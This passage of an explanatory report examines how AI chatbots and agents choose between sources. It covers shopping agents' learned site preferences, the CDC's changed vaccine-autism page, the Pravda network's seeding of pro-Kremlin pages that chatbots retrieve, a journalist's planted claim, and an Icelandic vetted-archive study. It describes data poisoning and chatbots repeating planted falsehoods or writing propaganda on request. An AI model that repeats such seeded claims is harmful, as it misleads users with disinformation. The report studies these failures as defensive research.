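(e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + νe^(β/2))

For example, with β = 0.5 and ν = 2, the score is 0.12, so the agent selects the site's items 12 percentage points more often than an average site's.

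All 12 models favoured some sites and avoided others in each of the three domains, and they mostly agreed on which. All of them favoured Walmart, for instance. A preference between two equally good items does the user little harm, although it may be unfair to the seller. Song and colleagues therefore also compared pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only cases in which the agent selected exactly one. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, agents typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. The figure fell to 2% when the sites were swapped, and was 19% when both sites were neutral.

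The sites might differ in ways that the requirements don't capture, so the researchers also swapped the source labels on pairs of items and left the text unchanged. For research papers, a favoured label raised the selection rate by 9 to 21 points, depending on the model. Newer Qwen and Llama models had stronger preferences than older ones in the same families, so there is no sign that progress alone will remove these preferences.

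Training can create such preferences. Song and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of products, rewarding them whenever they chose the better one. When an invented shop supplied the better product in 80% of the pairs, the models later chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time when both products were equally good. When the shop supplied the better product in 20% of the pairs, they chose its product only 25% to 29% of the time. With an even split, they had no preference.

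This resembles learning from a track record, but a track record is most useful when the reader can't judge the item directly. In the test with unequal items, the agents could see which item met more requirements and still often relied on the site to choose.

### What instructions can change

Telling a model to ignore a source's name doesn't work well. In the AllSides test, telling models not to be biased had little effect, and sometimes led them to choose left-leaning and centrist articles more often. Song and colleagues told shopping agents that a shop's web address had no relation to the price, but the rate at which the agents chose the favoured shop rose or fell by only about one point.

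Giving the model another basis for its choice works better. When Song and colleagues told agents that the disfavoured shop usually had low prices, the favoured shop's share fell by between 7 and 23 points. Adding the same suitable price to both products also reduced the preference in all five models they tested. Their explanation is that an agent uses the shop's reputation to fill in missing information. In a test by Khan and colleagues with sellers on Amazon, telling GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritise price increased how often it chose the cheapest seller from 48% to 70%.

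For disputed facts, this suggests telling a model which evidence to look for, such as the size of a trial, rather than telling it to be neutral. The shopping results may not carry over fully, because prices are much easier to compare than the quality of trials.

Asking a model which sources it trusts is also a poor way to predict its behavior. Schuster and colleagues asked their 13 models directly about credibility, covering 15 contrasts between sources. In 38 of the 195 cases, the model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it showed when documents conflicted. Khan and colleagues also found that stated and actual rankings often differed, and Wan and colleagues found little relation between the passages models rated as convincing and those they followed. Developers who want to know which sources a model believes therefore need to test it on conflicting documents.

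### Credibility labels

A developer can also give the model a judgment about each source. In credibility-aware generation, Pan and colleagues (2024) label each document's credibility and train the model to take the label into account. CONFACT, a collection of fact-checking questions with conflicting evidence, tests a similar idea by giving models background information about the media outlets involved.

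Such labels make the standard explicit, so users could in principle inspect it. They can come from paid analysts, as NewsGuard's scores do, from the developer's own judgment, or from a calculation like the one in RA-RAG. If the labels are wrong, even a model that follows them perfectly will favor the wrong sources.

Models may also interpret the labels inconsistently. Khan and colleagues replaced the names of news outlets with credentials, and found that models often treated an outlet's age differently from its founding year, although the two convey the same information. The models were much more consistent in handling one measure of how often a journal is cited. A label should therefore use wording that the developer has tested on the model that will read it.

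### When an official page changes

One weakness of ranking governments highest is that a government can publish a claim the evidence doesn't support. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did so on November 19, 2025, when it rewrote its page on vaccines and autism. The CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* (2024) stated that researchers had found no links between autism and any vaccine ingredients. The revised page opened by stating that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based, because studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. Koda, of CNN, reports that the agency made the change at the direction of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime anti-vaccine activist.

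Part of the new text reflects real gaps in the research. In 2012, the Institute of Medicine, a respected advisory body, found the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Evidence on the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine is much stronger. The revised page acknowledges that official reviews found high-strength evidence of no association, but disputes the underlying studies. *Cuidado con las afirmaciones falsas de los CDC sobre vacunas y autismo* (Rubio, 2026) describes one of the largest, which followed children born in Denmark between 1999 and 2010 and found no higher risk of autism among vaccinated children, including those with autistic siblings.

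The argument that studies haven't ruled out a link between vaccines and autism proves very little, because no study can exclude every possible effect. If a study's 95% confidence interval for the relative risk runs from 0.9 to 1.1, where 1 means no difference, the result is compatible with a 5% increase but makes a doubling extremely implausible. The CDC could still write that it had not ruled out a link. Since it could write this whether or not vaccines cause autism, the statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change a reader's odds that they do. Rubio reports that experts call the wording a rhetorical trap.

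The page also cites a Danish study of aluminium in vaccines that reported no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders. The CDC picked out a result from the study's supplementary tables, a higher risk of Asperger's syndrome among children born in certain years. Searching many subgroups tends to produce such findings by chance. If there is no real effect, 20 independent comparisons have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of producing at least one result that passes the usual 5% threshold.

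Scientific bodies rejected the change. The Infectious Diseases Society of America called it "reckless and harmful", according to Pharmaceutical Technology. Rubio reports that Susan Kressly, the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, demanded that the CDC stop using public money to spread false claims. The World Health Organization restated in December that there was no link, according to Expansión's *El movimiento antivacunas en EU pasa de las teorías de la conspiración* (2026). Kennedy's own research had not produced evidence of a link by August 2026, according to Seitz and Armour's *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (2026).

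The health department edited the page again in July 2026, when it needed Senator Bill Cassidy's support for its nominee to lead the CDC. *Vote on CDC nominee clinched with change to CDC’s website* (Owermohle, 2026) quotes new wording stating that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. But *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reports that the updated page still describes the claim that vaccines do not cause autism as not evidence-based.

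A model that simply put government sources first would have had to change its answer overnight in November 2025, without any new study. The November version of the page still had the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", but with an asterisk, explained in a footnote: the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of a Senate committee. A retrieval system that copied only the heading would have given the model the opposite message from one that copied the first key point.

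Repetition could also push a model either way, regardless of the quality of the studies. Statements from several medical societies might lead it to the right answer, and dozens of sites copying the CDC's new text might lead it to the wrong one. Schuster and colleagues used fictional facts to exclude what models had learned in training. Real assistants have learned about vaccine research in training, so the experiment can't predict how they would handle the page.

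### Whom should a model believe?

Schuster and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both describe which sources models favour, without claiming to know which they should favour. The experiment with fictional facts could not have settled this, because Sarah Kim has no true birth date to check the sources against. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but reject the idea of a perfect ranking of sources that holds in every context. Lobbyists can capture an institution, and people an institution has mistreated may describe its conduct more reliably than the institution does.

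Preferring official sources is still a reasonable default for many questions, such as a date of birth or the text of a law. It becomes dangerous when a model treats an agency's name as a permanent guarantee. The CDC's reliability depended on how its staff checked what it published. Former CDC official Fiona Havers said, according to Good Morning America, that several experts used to review changes to the agency's communications, but that under Kennedy its scientists "have been sidelined completely". The agency's name and web address stayed the same when the process changed. Wikipedia's editors can handle such a change by rating an outlet differently for different periods, as they did with CNET, but a model's learned preference doesn't distinguish between periods unless someone adds dates.

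Goldman's criteria would also have helped a reader or a model here. The person who ordered the change had long been committed to one side, and medical bodies in several countries disagreed with the change. Those bodies rely on many of the same studies, but they have the expertise to criticize them and did not all answer to the same official. A good answer could report what the studies found, say that the CDC's current wording differs, and explain when and how it changed. This would serve a parent better than repeating the CDC page or leaving it out.

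Many people did not defer to the CDC. In an August 2026 survey of 1,904 American adults, 55% felt closer to the pediatricians' statement that studies have repeatedly found no credible link between vaccines and autism, 18% felt closer to the CDC's revised wording, and 27% were unsure (International Business Times, *Most Americans Reject Vaccine-Autism Link, New Poll Finds*, 2026).

The Transmitter reports that private organizations are now trying to take over the CDC's role in informing the public about autism. One of them, the Coalition of Autism Scientists, is new, and a model that ranked sources by type or popularity would probably place it below the CDC, even though its members' research might make it the better guide on autism.

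## The Pravda network: false pages that AI systems retrieve

The CDC's new wording appeared on a real agency's website, whereas the Pravda network (*pravda* is Russian for "truth") consists of several hundred websites that pose as local news outlets and republish pro-Kremlin material.

### Many articles, few readers

The network first came to public attention through *Portal Kombat* (2024), a report on 193 sites by VIGINUM, the French government service that watches for foreign interference online. The oldest sites dated from 2013 and carried mostly harmless local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns. Five newer ones, launched in June 2023, addressed readers in Western countries that supported Ukraine. Software copied all of the sites' content from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, and translated it where necessary. One French article mistranslated the name of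 France's foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as "The Column".

VIGINUM attributed the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea. The European Union sanctioned the company and its founder in 2025, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026).

The five newer sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months, but in November 2023 they averaged only about 31,000 visits each. If they were still publishing at the same pace, they received roughly three visits for every new article.

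The widely quoted estimate that the Pravda network publishes 3.6 million articles a year comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). This US research group counted the articles on ten of the network's 97 sites over 48 hours and scaled up. More than half of the 2,134 articles came from the Serbian-language site, so a different ten sites could have given a very different total. The group thinks its estimate is too low because the sample missed some of the busiest sites. NewsGuard and others have since given 3.6 million as the network's output for 2024, although the group took its sample in early 2025. They probably all rely on the same estimate, so their agreement is little extra evidence for the figure. NewsGuard's figure for 2025 is 6.3 million.

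The American Sunlight Project suspected that the network was meant for language models. The sites had poor formatting, unreliable scrolling and no search function, which would be odd if the publisher wanted human readers. Researchers call the suspected tactic "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with false claims so that language models pick them up in training or through search. In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, told a conference there that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". More recently, Katharina Bews of the German broadcaster NDR analysed hundreds of thousands of articles on the German site and also concluded that they were written for chatbots, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

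This evidence doesn't establish what the operators intended. Dougan's remark shows that the idea existed, but a cheap automated site would look neglected whoever it was for. DFRLab points out that the network also gives sanctioned Russian outlets a way to reach foreign audiences. ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, found that 919 outside websites had linked to the network's articles in a year, so some people find and use them.

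The network's articles reach AI systems, whether or not that is the intention. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia contributors cited the network's sites, and that some answers from ChatGPT and Gemini used its content without mentioning its links to Russia.

### NewsGuard's audit

In March 2025 NewsGuard, which sells AI companies data for catching false claims, published the best-known test of the network's influence. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, explains that the test used 15 false claims the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. NewsGuard put each claim to every chatbot in three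 ways:

- **Innocent:** a neutral question about whether the claim is true.
- **Leading:** a question that assumes the claim is true and asks for details.
- **Malign:** a request of the kind a propagandist might make, for text that spreads the claim.

This gave 450 answers. The Decoder reports that 33.5% repeated the claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% were inconclusive. Fifty-six answers linked directly to the network's articles.

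The 33.5% figure corresponds to 151 false answers. Across the audit, 56 answers linked to the network, so at least 95 of the false ones did not. Since the network only republishes material from elsewhere, a chatbot could have found the same claim on a Russian state site or a social media account. The audit therefore shows that chatbots repeated claims the network carried, but not how often they got them from the network.

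### The data void explanation

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). On April 22, 2025, they put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern. They ran four copies of each chatbot in each city, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited the network.

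Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's audit. Three more were about broad claims that the press had widely debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five were about details found only in pro-Kremlin stories, such as the claim that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

| Kind of question | Answers | Answers citing the network |
|---|---|---|
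| From NewsGuard | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Broad claims | 96 | 0 |
| Narrow claims | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming had worked, the chatbots would have cited the network on all kinds of questions. Instead, they cited it only where few other sources were available, which suggests that data voids were the cause. Most of the answers citing the network did not endorse the claim in question. Four used the network's articles to support the claim, ten presented them as part of a set of conflicting reports, and nearly all the rest either called the claim unverified or linked it to disinformation. Only one answer explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

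All 34 citations came from five combinations of question and chatbot, and 28 of the citations were from Copilot. Copies of a chatbot usually gave the same answer, so the 416 answers contain much less information than 416 independent tests would.

Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers but never cited the network. A data void may explain why Copilot cited Pravda, but it doesn't explain why Gemini was wrong. Gemini may have drawn on its training data, used a page it did not cite, or simply made a mistake. Alyukov and colleagues think hallucination is unlikely because several chatbots made the same errors, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully rule it out.

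Deliberate seeding and data voids are compatible explanations. A planted page has the best chance of reaching an answer when few good pages compete with it, so a successful seeding campaign would produce the same pattern of citations as data voids alone. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network aiming at data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas this one copies everything. But when copying takes almost no effort, the operators don't need to target particular subjects. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi 2025), by one of the NewsGuard researchers, treats seeding and data voids as parts of the same process. Sadeghi's example is Jepp Hansen, a Danish pilot who supposedly died in a Russian strike on Ukraine. Hansen did not exist, so there was no earlier coverage to contradict the story.

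### Why 33% and 5%?

The kinds of question probably account for part of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues asked only neutral questions, while two-thirds of NewsGuard's were leading or malign. If NewsGuard's neutral questions had also produced false answers 5% of the time, the other two kinds would have needed an average of about 48% to reach 33.5% overall:

(5 + 48 + 48) / 3 ≈ 33.5

That is possible but high, so other differences probably mattered too. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malign questions as realistic, since some users want support for what they already believe and some are propagandists. This is a good reason to include those questions, but not to average their results with the rest, because a chatbot that writes propaganda on request has failed to refuse, which is a different fault from trusting a bad page.

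According to the same document, repeating an audit weeks later will probably give different results, because companies update their models and new debunks appear. Alyukov and colleagues ran their test nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, which had drawn attention to the claims. They also tested four chatbots rather than ten. NewsGuard doesn't normally publish scores for individual chatbots, so nobody else can check whether those four did better than the other six.

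Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its rules for classifying answers. They also say NewsGuard mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The second criticism doesn't seem to apply to the 33% figure, because the breakdown in The Decoder has a separate category for debunking. But without the classification rules, outsiders can't tell how NewsGuard treated borderline answers.

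Neither percentage measures how often ordinary users see Russian disinformation, because the questions in both studies covered only claims that Russian outlets were already spreading. Alyukov and colleagues think users are unlikely to encounter it under normal conditions.

### Later tests

NewsGuard's audits, which cover false news in general and not only the Pravda network, found that chatbots spread falsehoods 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Among the questions they answered, the rate rose from 26% (18 of every 69) to 35%, so much of the apparent increase came from chatbots declining fewer questions. In January 2026 the rate was a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False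 Claim Monitor* (2026).

Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, tested the free version of Claude on ten false Russian claims. Claude repeated the claims in 3 of 20 answers to innocent and leading questions, and cited Russian state-affiliated media each time. In NewsGuard's seven earlier audits, it had cited such media in only 4% of answers to similar questions. The increase rests on only three answers. If the true rate were still 4% and the answers were independent, the probability of three or more such answers out of 20 would be about 4%. But NewsGuard asked about each claim twice, so the answers weren't fully independent, and the evidence that Claude got worse is weaker than this probability suggests.

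One of the three answers contained both a source error and a grounding error. Claude said that 450 Ukrainians die every month trying to cross the river Tisza to avoid military service. A Pravda site had published the claim and falsely attributed it to Human Rights Watch. Claude also cited an article by the Russian state outlet RT, but that article gave a total of 45 deaths.

Exposing the network may have helped it. Marc Faddoul, director of the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, told NewsGuard that articles about the network often link to its sites. Those links could raise the sites' search rankings, because PageRank counts links from critical articles the same way as any others.

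Chatbots did better in a test that NewsGuard ran with the US public broadcaster NPR. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers asked six chatbots one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims. On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted muddled answers as failures, so the other quarter includes some answers that were partly right.

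NPR compared how often AI answers did nothing to challenge a false claim with how often the relevant links on the first page of ordinary search results offered only false information. Chatbots failed less often than the search results, but the AI summaries shown above the results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, while Microsoft Bing's failed to challenge most of them. A user who relied on the links instead of chatbots would therefore have been somewhat worse off on these questions.

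Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the supposed failures gave useful context and links. Microsoft said that its answers were grounded in search results, which doesn't help when the results are false. It also stopped showing summaries for the failed queries that NPR had shared with it, but this doesn't fix similar queries. Anthropic said that Claude was designed to note when claims are disputed or sources conflict.

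A harder test came from the Global Disinformation Index in October 2026. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes questions written to target data voids, using claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and the mainstream press barely covers. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%, but many of those answers attributed the claim to Russia or added a warning. Claude presented it as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%. These amount to about 20% and 34% of all their answers, which are the figures to compare with NewsGuard's 33%.

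In one test, researchers asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Some answers said yes, some reported Russia's claim with or without a warning, and some said there was no evidence. A user who asks only once cannot tell which kind of answer they have received.

AI systems also repeat claims from Russian sources outside the Pravda network. The think tank Demos studied one such source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which is under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that of 3,000 answers from five models, about one in six supported or amplified the foundation's claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them.

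### Block the sites or fill the gaps?

If deliberate seeding is the main problem, developers should keep the sites out of training data and search results. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed Pravda domains from its training data, along with others under EU sanctions. NewsGuard sells AI companies a service, FAILSafe, that tracks such sites.

Sadeghi promotes FAILSafe but explains that blocking isn't enough, because the network keeps adding domains and the same stories are available from the sources it draws on. In NewsGuard's May 2025 audit, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the claims, citing other Russian propaganda. GDI found something similar when it gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. The list reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers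 that agreed with the false claim was about the same in both conditions (10 and 13), though the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

If data voids are the main problem, reliable sources have to fill them. Alyukov and colleagues recommend supporting good journalism and adding warnings to searches that return few reliable results. Search engines could pass these warnings on to chatbots. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when reliable sources are scarce, and that including fact-checks in the training data may greatly improve their answers. The gaps are largest in languages with few speakers. Sadeghi points to tests in which chatbots were particularly likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages.

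This remedy is slow, though, and invented events are especially difficult to correct. Newspapers don't report that a village has not fallen, or that an invented pilot has not died, until someone claims otherwise. Fact-checkers can respond only once the claim is circulating, and people will ask chatbots about it before the fact-checks are published.

In the meantime, a model can check whether the pages it retrieves all trace back to one source. Claude did this in the Volnoye answer that GDI quotes, saying that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the defence ministry and that it could not find independent confirmation. In NPR's test, ChatGPT gave a similar warning about the number of signatures on a petition in Taiwan. Both answers counted many pages as one source, as Goldman recommended for the guru's followers. This is especially important for language models because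 they tend to favour repeated claims.

Such a warning has to come early in the answer. Meta AI told NPR's testers that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported on thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally. It did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. *Le Point* had never published the story, which came from a video imitating the magazine.

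### A hot dog champion and fake shops

One person without government backing can exploit a data void. Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, falsely described himself as a champion hot dog eater, and AI assistants repeated the claim within a day. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* reports that the experiment worked on both ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews.

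Germain's claim was harmless, and one success doesn't show how often such attempts fail. But the claim was very easy to doubt, since the only evidence for it was praise on his own website. A system that applied even Goldman's test for interest and bias would have attributed the claim to Germain instead of stating it as fact.

Users can lose money when chatbots recommend risky shopping sites. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Some of the sites impersonated real retailers, some used the identities of retailers that had closed, and others sold knockoffs.

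Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and only 9% warned the user. Some questions were about topics where good information is often scarce, such as whether a brand has regional websites. These seemed to produce more risky answers, so the rates don't apply to shopping questions in general. Even so, one risky shop in 25 answers is a lot when the user's next step is to enter a card number.

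### Which signs are hard to fake?

Once publishers know which signs of reliability a reader or program looks for, they can imitate them, and the signs become less useful. Suppose that 90% of reliable pages and 30% of unreliable ones list their references. A list of references then multiplies the odds that a page is reliable by the likelihood ratio, 0.9/0.3 = 3. If unreliable publishers add references until 90% of their pages have them, and reliable pages stay the same, the ratio falls to 1 and a list of references is no longer evidence that a page is reliable.

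Whether imitation is worthwhile depends on its cost. If faking a sign costs C, and gives a probability q of gaining B, it pays when

qB > C

Software can now easily produce a polished layout, a measured tone and long lists of citations. Publishing a large number of pages is nearly as easy, as the Pravda network shows. A standard based on these signs will mostly catch careless publishers.

How hard a long track record is to fake depends on what it contains. The American Sunlight Project looked at 100 articles that the network's US site had published on one day in January 2025, and found that 20 were about a real plane crash in Washington. A site that copies ordinary news can build up many true statements with no effort, and a method like Knowledge-Based Trust could give it a good score. Age is no guarantee either, since some of the scam shops posed as retailers that had once been genuine.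 A record is much harder to fake if it consists of a publisher's own reports on disputed matters, and later events or other people's evidence confirmed those reports.

Independent confirmation is hard for a liar to get because it requires the cooperation of people the liar doesn't control. Hundreds of sites with one owner only look like independent confirmation. But the check can be easy for the reader. Searching *Le Point*'s website would have shown that it had no such story, and NewsGuard says that Claude apparently didn't do this when it repeated the claim.

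Accountability is also hard to imitate if it goes beyond a name on a page. A publisher with a known owner and an office can lose customers or a lawsuit if it invents stories. The operators of an anonymous site can close it and open another, so a bad reputation hardly affects them.

Relying on signs that are hard to fake disadvantages honest newcomers. A shop that opened last month has no more history than a scam, and in Podqi's test, risky sites were already most likely to displace smaller brands.

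## An Icelandic public service: a vetted archive compared with open web search

One way to keep planted pages out of an answer is to let the model read only documents that experts have already checked. The University of Iceland has such a collection in the archive of Evrópuvefur, its public service that answers questions about the European Union in Icelandic. The archive holds 742 answers, which 87 contributors wrote between 2011 and 2013, when Iceland was negotiating to join. The talks stopped in 2013 and the service went largely dormant. In 2026 the university was preparing to reopen it with a language model, because Icelanders were to vote on 29 August on whether to resume the talks.

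Before the launch, Einarsson and colleagues compared the archive with open web search. The archive lets the university control what the model reads, but it has nothing on events since 2013. Web search returns results for almost any question, but they include pages that nobody at the university would vouch for. Icelandic has only about 370,000 speakers, so data voids are a particular risk.

### 287 questions, each answered twice

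The service had no users yet, so the researchers generated the questions. They started from Esbvaktin, a fact-checking site about the referendum that a doctoral student at the university had built with the help of AI. They grouped passages from the site by theme and had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write questions from a varied selection of them. A second model checked that each question made sense on its own. This left 287 questions, just over half of them about policy reasoning or the positions in the debate.

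Gemini models then answered every question twice. In archive mode, the software retrieved the closest matches from about 670 articles on EU subjects, and the prompt instructed the model to say if they didn't contain enough information. In web mode, the model wrote the searches and chose the pages itself, with a list of trusted sites to prefer.

The five reviewers were social science students (three master's students, a doctoral student and a bachelor's student) with a background in European affairs. They earned 1,500 krónur, about €10.45, for each answer they reviewed. They reviewed 449 of the 574 answers, some more than once, for a total of 551 evaluations. In each evaluation, they answered yes or no to seven criteria, which were whether the answer addressed the question, was accurate, used relevant sources, was free of hallucinations, had an appropriate scope, read well in Icelandic and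 was publishable with minor edits. They could also flag any cited source they considered unfit.

### What the reviewers flagged

Reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers, or 35%. Of their 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for untrustworthiness and 23 for irrelevance. The answers cited 1,088 sources, an average of 5.8 each, so reviewers flagged about 10% of the citations. If the flags had fallen at random, about 46% of the answers would have had at least one (1 − 0.9^5.8). The actual share was lower, probably because weak sources tended to appear in the same answers.

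For the archive, the figure was 16 answers out of 262, or 6%. This figure and the one for web pages measure different things, so they don't show that the archive was about six times as trustworthy. Editors had already approved the archive's articles, so the review form let students flag them only as outdated. For web pages, the form offered "untrustworthy" and "irrelevant" but not "outdated". The 6% therefore measures how often the archive's age was a problem, and the study has no figure for how often the archive's articles were untrustworthy.

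The 35% isn't an estimate of source error either. In their 77 written comments on web sources, the reviewers mostly objected to the kind of source. They complained 17 times about partisan outlets, 16 times about opinion pieces, and 15 times about second-hand reports where the answer could have cited the original. They seldom pointed to a false statement. One student flagged a news site because it was unfamiliar and a Google search turned up little about it, but said its information seemed correct.

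Some reviewers judged sources by the claim they had to support, as Wikipedia's editors do. One reviewer flagged a page when an answer used it for facts, but accepted the same page when another answer used it to describe what people were arguing about. Reviewers flagged the mainstream news portal Vísir eight times, and all the flags for untrustworthiness were on opinion pieces submitted by members of the public. A single score for the whole site would not have distinguished those pieces from the rest of its content.

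### Coverage against trust

Web search answered far more of the questions. Among the 179 questions that reviewers saw in both modes, it answered 82 that the archive did not, and the archive answered only eight that web search did not. The other criteria look different once the unanswered questions are left out:

| Share of evaluations that passed | Archive, all | Web, all | Archive, answered only | Web, answered only |
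|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 48.5% | 91.5% | – | – |
| Factually accurate | 71.0% | 80.7% | 89% | 85% |
| Reads well in Icelandic | 85.4% | 78.9% | 92% | 81% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 52.4% | 67.3% | 87% | 72% |

The difference in accuracy among answered questions was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the two modes are equally accurate. If the evaluations are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from the archive being about 3 percentage points less accurate to about 11 points more accurate. The archive may also have answered an easier set of questions, because articles from 2013 are more useful for questions about settled history than for questions about this year's campaign. Einarsson and colleagues therefore call this comparison exploratory.

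The archive's low scores in the first column come mostly from replies saying, in effect, that Evrópuvefur's material didn't contain enough information. The model gave such a reply in 87% of the evaluations where the archive failed to answer. The scoring counted this as a failure to answer, and these replies usually failed several other criteria too, because they contained little that could be called accurate or publishable. The same disclaimer appeared in 70% of all archive answers, so roughly a quarter of them seem to have included it and still passed, presumably by giving a partial answer.

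A public service arguably ought to behave like this when it has no good evidence. OpenAI's published rules also rank no answer above a wrong one. How much better depends on the stakes, which a small calculation can show. Let a right answer be worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, and treat every unanswered question as an abstention. The average value per question is then

archive: 0.485 × (0.89 − 0.11L)

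web: 0.915 × (0.85 − 0.15L)

Web search scores higher until L reaches about 4.1. For someone settling an argument over dinner, a wrong answer is probably not four times as bad as a right one is good, so web search is the better choice. For a university whose standing depends on being right in a heated campaign, a wrong answer may well be that bad. The break-even point is sensitive to the small difference in accuracy between the two modes. If both were right 87% of the time, web search would score higher until L reached 6.7, where answering would be no better than silence in either mode.

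An abstention also isn't always worth zero, because someone who gets no answer may then ask a commercial chatbot, whose sources will be no better vetted. The service could reduce that risk by naming a better source. From July, for example, the National Electoral Commission's *Information website on the matter of referendum* (2026) directed voters to an official site with impartial information on the vote.

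The two modes could also work together. In several web answers, reviewers noticed that the model had not used a better article from Evrópuvefur's own archive, such as its account of the conditions for adopting the euro. The researchers had left the archive off the list of trusted sites so that they could test the rest of the web. They suggest adding it for the public version as an easy improvement, but their own test of the list, described below, gives little reason to expect that this would help much. A more dependable design would query the archive first and search the web only when the archive has no answer.

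### Why good writing was no warning

In this study, weak sources mostly didn't lead to visibly weak answers, so an ordinary quality check might not catch them. Web answers with a flagged source addressed the question about as often as the others (90% against 93%), stayed in scope about as often (90% against 95%), and read well in Icelandic less often (73% against 83%). None of these differences was statistically significant.

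The answers are about equally fluent and on topic whether the source is good or bad, which makes sense given how they are produced. The model writes the sentences itself, so their fluency depends on the model and not on the source page. The search engine selects pages by topic, and an angry column about fishing quotas is as much on topic as a government report.

Einarsson and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they write that these qualities carry no signal about the sources. All the differences are in the same direction, and with so few flagged answers the study could easily miss a real gap of ten points. But even a gap of that size would help a reader very little. Learning that an answer reads well would lower the probability of a flagged source from 35%, the rate for all web answers, to about 32%, and learning that it reads badly would raise it to about 46%.

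The reviewers' overall verdict differed much more. They considered 47% of the answers with flagged sources publishable with minor edits, compared with 81% of the rest. The researchers take this as a sign that a careful editor senses part of the problem. However, the same student flagged the sources and gave the verdict in one sitting, and would be likely to hesitate to publish an answer after objecting to its evidence. An editor who hadn't checked the sources might not have hesitated.

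### A list of trusted sites in the prompt

The prompt for web mode listed about a hundred sites to prefer, including EU institutions, Icelandic ministries, statistics offices and some news outlets. It also included an instruction to avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites. To test whether these instructions worked, Einarsson and colleagues ran all 287 questions through web search twice more in April 2026, once with the instructions and once without.

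With the instructions, 21% of 1,183 citations went to listed sites, compared with 12% of 1,330 without them. The share nearly doubled, but about four in five citations still went elsewhere. For the comparison, the researchers removed the whole passage on choosing sources, so the difference reflects the list and the general advice together, and the list alone may have had even less effect. The effect was probably weak partly because the model can cite only what its search returns, and a preference in the prompt doesn't add a ministry's page to the results. Instructions also had little effect on which shops the agents tested by Song and colleagues favoured.

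Following the list doesn't guarantee good sources, and the list itself is debatable. It leaves out the public broadcaster RÚV, the country's most widely used news source and the one the public considers most independent of political interests. It includes the site of European Movement Ireland, a pro-EU group, although the same prompt includes an instruction to avoid advocacy groups as evidence for factual claims.

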